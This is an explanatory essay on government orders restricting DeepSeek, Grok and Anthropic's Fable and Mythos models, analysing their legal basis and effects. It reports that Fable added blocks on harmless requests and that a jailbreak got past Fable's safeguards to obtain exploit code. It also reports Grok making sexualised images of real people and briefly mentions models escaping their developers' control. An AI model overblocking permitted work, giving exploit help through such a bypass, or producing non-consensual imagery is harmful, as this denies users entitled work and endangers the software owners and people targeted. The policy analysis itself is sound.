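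South Korea's privacy commission achieved more with a milder request. It advised DeepSeek to suspend new downloads while the company fixed its problems, and DeepSeek agreed. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. This included users' prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending those prompts, published a Korean privacy policy and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. Downloads resumed after ten weeks.

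| Service and country | Authority and law | Start | What stopped | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Garante; GDPR | 30 January 2025 | Use of data from people in Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy commission, with the company's agreement; privacy law | 15 February 2025 | New downloads | 28 April 2025 |
| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry; rules for online services | 10 January 2026 | Access to Grok | 1 February 2026, on conditions |
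| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator; communications law | 11 January 2026 | Access to Grok | 23 January 2026 |
| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime and telecoms authorities; laws on cybercrime and child protection | Mid-January 2026 | Access to Grok | About a week later |

The Italian order against DeepSeek shows how a temporary restriction can become almost permanent. It had much the same legal form as the order against ChatGPT, but OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. A block gives a regulator bargaining power only if the company would rather accept the regulator's conditions than lose the market.

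Both orders also had limited effect because DeepSeek had published its model's weights. Anyone in Rome or Seoul could still legally download the model and run it on their own computer, or use it through another company's website. This was good for privacy, because their questions then never reached DeepSeek. But the orders would not have reduced any danger from what the model itself could do.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

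In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January. It complained that the companies' responses relied mainly on users to report abuse and did not address the tool's design. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines within the week.

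xAI had already limited image requests on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, which critics saw as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for anyone, and that it would block the creation of such images wherever they were illegal. Philippine officials restored access after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools that had caused the concern. Malaysia did so once it was satisfied with the new safeguards. Indonesia accepted a letter from X that listed its measures, and warned that it would block Grok again if the company broke its word.

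It is hard to say how much the three blocks contributed to X's concessions. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of X's main concession. Either could cost the company much more than losing Grok's users in Malaysia. The blocks were also easy to avoid, since Grok's account on X kept answering people in Indonesia and Malaysia while the chatbot was supposedly unavailable there. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new limits found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told that those people had not consented.

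The blocks had a clearer effect on public debate, turning victims' complaints into an international dispute within days. They came from countries that usually have little say over American technology companies. The same week, the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims of such images sue the people who made them. As with other deepfakes, people didn't need technical knowledge to see the harm.

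### How far these powers reach

None of these orders targeted the gravest risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, two weeks before the Italian block, and on 22 March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The Garante's nine conditions did not cover GPT-4's capabilities. Privacy law gave the Garante no obvious power to ask about them, and it could lift the block without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

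These authorities acted quickly because they already had the laws they needed. The Garante issued its order ten days after the data leak, relying on duties that EU legislators had agreed seven years earlier. Nobody had to define a frontier model or measure its capabilities. A regulator might act just as fast on cyberattacks or loss of control if it had equally clear duties to enforce, but in most countries no such duties exist.

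Regulators have occasionally used privacy law to restrict AI training. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to stop training its models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August it went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Both companies could still train on other data, so the restrictions protected people's posts without limiting how capable the models became.

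A national block also restricts only the use of a service within that country. While Italians could not log in to ChatGPT, OpenAI went on running and improving its models in the United States. A block is enough if the harm occurs when someone in Italy uses the service. It does very little about a model that could attack Italian computers from a data centre in Texas, or escape its developer's control before release. To address those dangers, Italy would need help from the country where the developer works.

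## The US order against two Anthropic models, and what short restrictions show

The United States, where most frontier developers work, can withdraw a model worldwide, which Italy could not do. It did so in June 2026 with a letter to Anthropic, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any intent to license frontier models.

### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests and blocked those that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

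Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Senior officials learned of this within three days of the launch.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before they gave an order, but they describe the next hours differently. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the account of David Sacks, who had left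 his post as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired a presidential council. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls.

The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give foreign nationals in any country, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

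### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including a much weaker one of its own, could write the same exploit code.

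Anthropic had an interest in that result, but many outsiders agreed. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The letter began with 54 signatories, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* soon reported more than 120. Some signatories sell security products and wanted access to the models, but they also had the expertise to judge the claim.

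The dispute was partly about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it lets attackers do substantially more than they already could with other tools. Under a capability test, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if its competitors have the same one. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk test. The case for the capability test is that it is easier to administer and that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, but the test would cover nearly every frontier model. The administration restricted only Anthropic's models, which is hard to justify under a capability test if other companies' models could do the same things.

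CAISI, the government's testing centre, could have helped settle this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covers the original safeguards, the government's specialists did not share the alarm behind the order. But CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so the only public account of its researchers' view is Anthropic's.

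### An old law in a new use

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

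Lawyers doubted whether either ground could support the order. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. Fable's users also never receive the model, because its weights stay on Anthropic's servers and users receive only its answers. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

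The department's best reply is probably that access could give away much of what the weights contain through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparison with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make ordinary software an export, it is unclear why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

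The military-intelligence ground also did not fit a worldwide ban well. It concerns named countries, but the letter treated a Canadian engineer at Anthropic the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they gave someone the information needed to build cyberweapons. But the government could ban all foreign access on that basis only if it showed that Anthropic's filters did not work.

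No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once access returned. A short order can therefore end before a court reviews it, which leaves the government free to try the same legal theory again.

### Secrecy and suspicion

The administration did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that secrecy is normal for such letters, but that an order this broad had no precedent.

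The government's silence made it easier to suspect that a grudge was behind the order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use a model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the order partly to personality differences. It quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said the solution might be an "attitude fix", which would give the company no safety standard to meet.

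On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the department skipped a legally required process of public notice and consultation between agencies. Two of the four members, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills five weeks later that would give officials a statutory power to stop a model, so they evidently did not object to such a power in principle.

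### How the order ended

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June by allowing a list of American organisations to use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable stayed offline. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for this decision and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is not a neutral source, since it is the law firm that represented Legion, but readers can easily check its description of the missing procedures against the letter.

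Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and after Fable returned, some users complained that it had become worse at routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for joint research. It also called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Shortly before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

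### Five restrictions compared

The table compares the US order with the earlier blocks of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok.

| | US: Fable and Mythos | Italy: ChatGPT | Italy: DeepSeek | South Korea: DeepSeek | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines: Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal power | Export-control law, in a disputed new use | EU privacy law | EU privacy law, which DeepSeek said did not apply | Privacy law, used to advise instead of order | Laws on communications, online services and cybercrime |
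| Single decision-maker | Yes, the commerce secretary, after talks involving the White House | Yes, the privacy regulator | Yes, the privacy regulator | Yes, the privacy regulator, with the company's agreement | Yes in Indonesia and Malaysia; several agencies in the Philippines |
| Visible trigger | No, a private research report | Yes, a data leak | No single event | No single event | Yes, sexualised images of real people |
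| Firm | Domestic | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| Length | 18 days | Four weeks | Still in force in March 2026 | Ten weeks | One to three weeks |
| Exit terms | Negotiated privately | Nine published conditions | None agreed | Changes to how it handled data | Promised or completed safeguards |
| Lasting rule | None, but officials may reimpose the order | None, though OpenAI kept its product changes | None beyond the block | None | None, though Indonesia threatened another block |

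In almost every case one authority could decide alone. A visible scandal helped in some countries but was clearly not necessary.

The American case is the only one in which a government acted against a leading company of its own country. The US government did so while competing with China, and it took a cybersecurity tool away from both allies and possible enemies. Officials were therefore willing to accept large costs to American industry when they thought the danger was immediate. But Anthropic was out of favour, so its treatment is weak evidence of what they would do to a company they liked. OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners on 26 June, then more widely in July.

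### Do these cases prove that inaction is a choice?

Someone who wants faster regulation could argue as follows.

1. Several governments have stopped an AI service within days, and one of them stopped a leading product of its own industry.
2. They used existing laws and did not wait for public understanding or an international agreement.
3. A government that can do this can also impose lasting rules on advanced AI.
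4. A government that can impose lasting rules but does not has chosen inaction.
5. So the governments that leave advanced AI unregulated have chosen to.

The first premise is true. The second is also true, except that nobody knows whether the US order was lawful, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours instead of challenging it in court. A company that sued immediately might have won.

The third premise is much weaker, because stopping one service is far easier than setting up permanent regulation. Lutnick's letter named two models and one company. A law has to specify which models it covers, how much risk is acceptable, who measures that risk and how a company can appeal, and it must work for companies and models that legislators have not yet heard of.

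The jailbreak shows how hard it can be to write a general standard. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so regulators must define how serious a jailbreak has to be before officials can act. No agreed scale existed in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Lutnick could decide about Fable without answering any of these questions in public, but a regulator writing a general standard would have to answer them.

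The fourth premise treats a government as if it were one person, which fits a minister better than a legislature. Suppose 35 senators would vote only for an AI law that overrides state rules, 35 would vote only for one that preserves them, and 30 want no law. Neither version gets more than 35 votes, so the Senate passes no law even though only 30 senators chose inaction.

However, this reply is a weaker excuse for the executive branch. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify which technical features make a model dangerous and publish a control in a temporary category of its export list. Such a rule would apply to every developer and would not need a new statute, although companies could challenge it on the same grounds as the letter. The framework that officials finished in August is voluntary and secret. The administration claimed the power to license one company's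 models, then chose not to write public criteria for every company's models.

The reply is also weaker when applied to modest rules. A duty to publish safety plans doesn't require anyone to decide how dangerous a jailbreak is, so the difficulty of running a licensing system can't explain why the United States has no federal disclosure law.

### Whether restrictions prepare the public

A short restriction might make people more willing to accept lasting rules by showing them that officials can stop an AI system without seriously harming anyone. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge grew in roughly this way after drivers had tried it.

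Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable was offline, and found that 81% wanted the federal government to be able to keep an AI system off the market if it "is found to pose a risk". In safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 15% the companies. Republicans and Democrats barely differed on either question, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). But no earlier poll asked the same questions, so these answers can't show whether the order changed anyone's mind. The first question also assumes that somebody has already found a risk, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was one.

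The Annenberg surveys are better evidence because they included the same question before and after the order. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed between the spring survey and the summer one, which began four days after the order (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026). The order therefore had no large effect on that view in either direction, though the surveys could easily have missed a shift of two or three points.

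One reason may be that few people noticed. Only about half of the adults in Verasight's poll had heard of Claude, and fewer than one in ten had used it in the past month. Fable's users lost a product that had existed for three days, and they could switch to an older model. Stockholm's drivers, by contrast, lived with the charge for seven months. The reaction could be very different if officials withdrew a chatbot that millions had relied on for years.

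Restrictions may do more to prepare legislators. The order gave Congress an example of what happens when officials have to improvise, and within six weeks members of both parties had introduced two bills that included a power to halt a model. But the Hugging Face attack became public in the same period and is a more likely cause. Obernolte had also circulated a draft in June. Comparing that draft with the July bill would show whether the bill's sponsors added the power to suspend models after the order.

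In Europe, a general law did follow a short restriction. EU negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models a little over seven months after Italy lifted its block of ChatGPT. But national governments had decided in December 2022, before the block, that the AI Act should cover such systems, so the block could at most have strengthened an existing plan.

### Whether they discredit regulation

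An abrupt, secretive order could instead persuade people that officials can't be trusted with power over AI. Anthropic's customers lost a product overnight, and those who build their own services on it had no say. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act can now cite a real case when they warn that officials would abuse a power to suspend models.

Most of the order's critics, however, wanted a better procedure. The security professionals asked for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and the four House members wanted criteria. Even *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI that questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, calls for a predictable process if they do. The order therefore seems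 to have discredited the use of private letters to restrict models more than it discredited regulation in general.

No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether this order was justified. The closest is a February survey of 1,976 adults about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In that survey, 47% called penalising the company government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security, while 45% opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and 35% supported it. Four months later, Verasight found that 30% of people trusted the government to judge whether the model was safe and 14% trusted Anthropic, though most said they didn't know enough to answer.

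The two polls asked different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that opinion changed. In February Anthropic was insisting on limits, and in June the government was. Americans who mainly want somebody to restrain AI could have sided with Anthropic in February and with the government in June without changing their minds.

Pollsters could test more fairly whether the order damaged trust by repeating the question Fox News asked in January about confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. If confidence fell most among people who had heard of the order, the claim that the order discredited regulation would be much stronger.

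### Whether they take the place of regulation

A government that can stop a model by letter has less need for a law. It can choose when to act and against whom, without a vote. Companies may also cooperate more readily after seeing a competitor's models stopped. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order stopped Anthropic's models, and Spencer Fane argues that the threat of such orders makes the administration's voluntary framework coercive in practice.

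Events after June fit this claim fairly well. The US government obtained private commitments from Anthropic, then a voluntary framework in August and the voluntary Accord in September, but it enacted no binding duties for frontier developers. Trump had opposed such duties long before the order, but the order may have made his position easier to maintain, because he can now say that the government can stop a dangerous model whenever it needs to.

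There is also some evidence against substitution. Members of Congress introduced stricter bills after the order, and the EU completed its AI Act after Italy had used privacy law to take a chatbot offline. If officials or legislators begin to cite the export-control letter as a reason not to pass the FRONTIER Act, that would be direct evidence that the letter has become a substitute for legislation.

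Export control would be a bad substitute for a law like the FRONTIER Act, partly because it gives officials too much power in some cases and too little in others. The Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws would probably not qualify, so the Act would have given Lutnick no basis for his June order. But he could have used the Act to stop a model that was dangerous inside Anthropic's own offices, whereas his order let the company's American staff keep running and training both models. To prevent another order like the one in June, Congress would also have to decide whether giving a foreigner access to a chatbot is an export.
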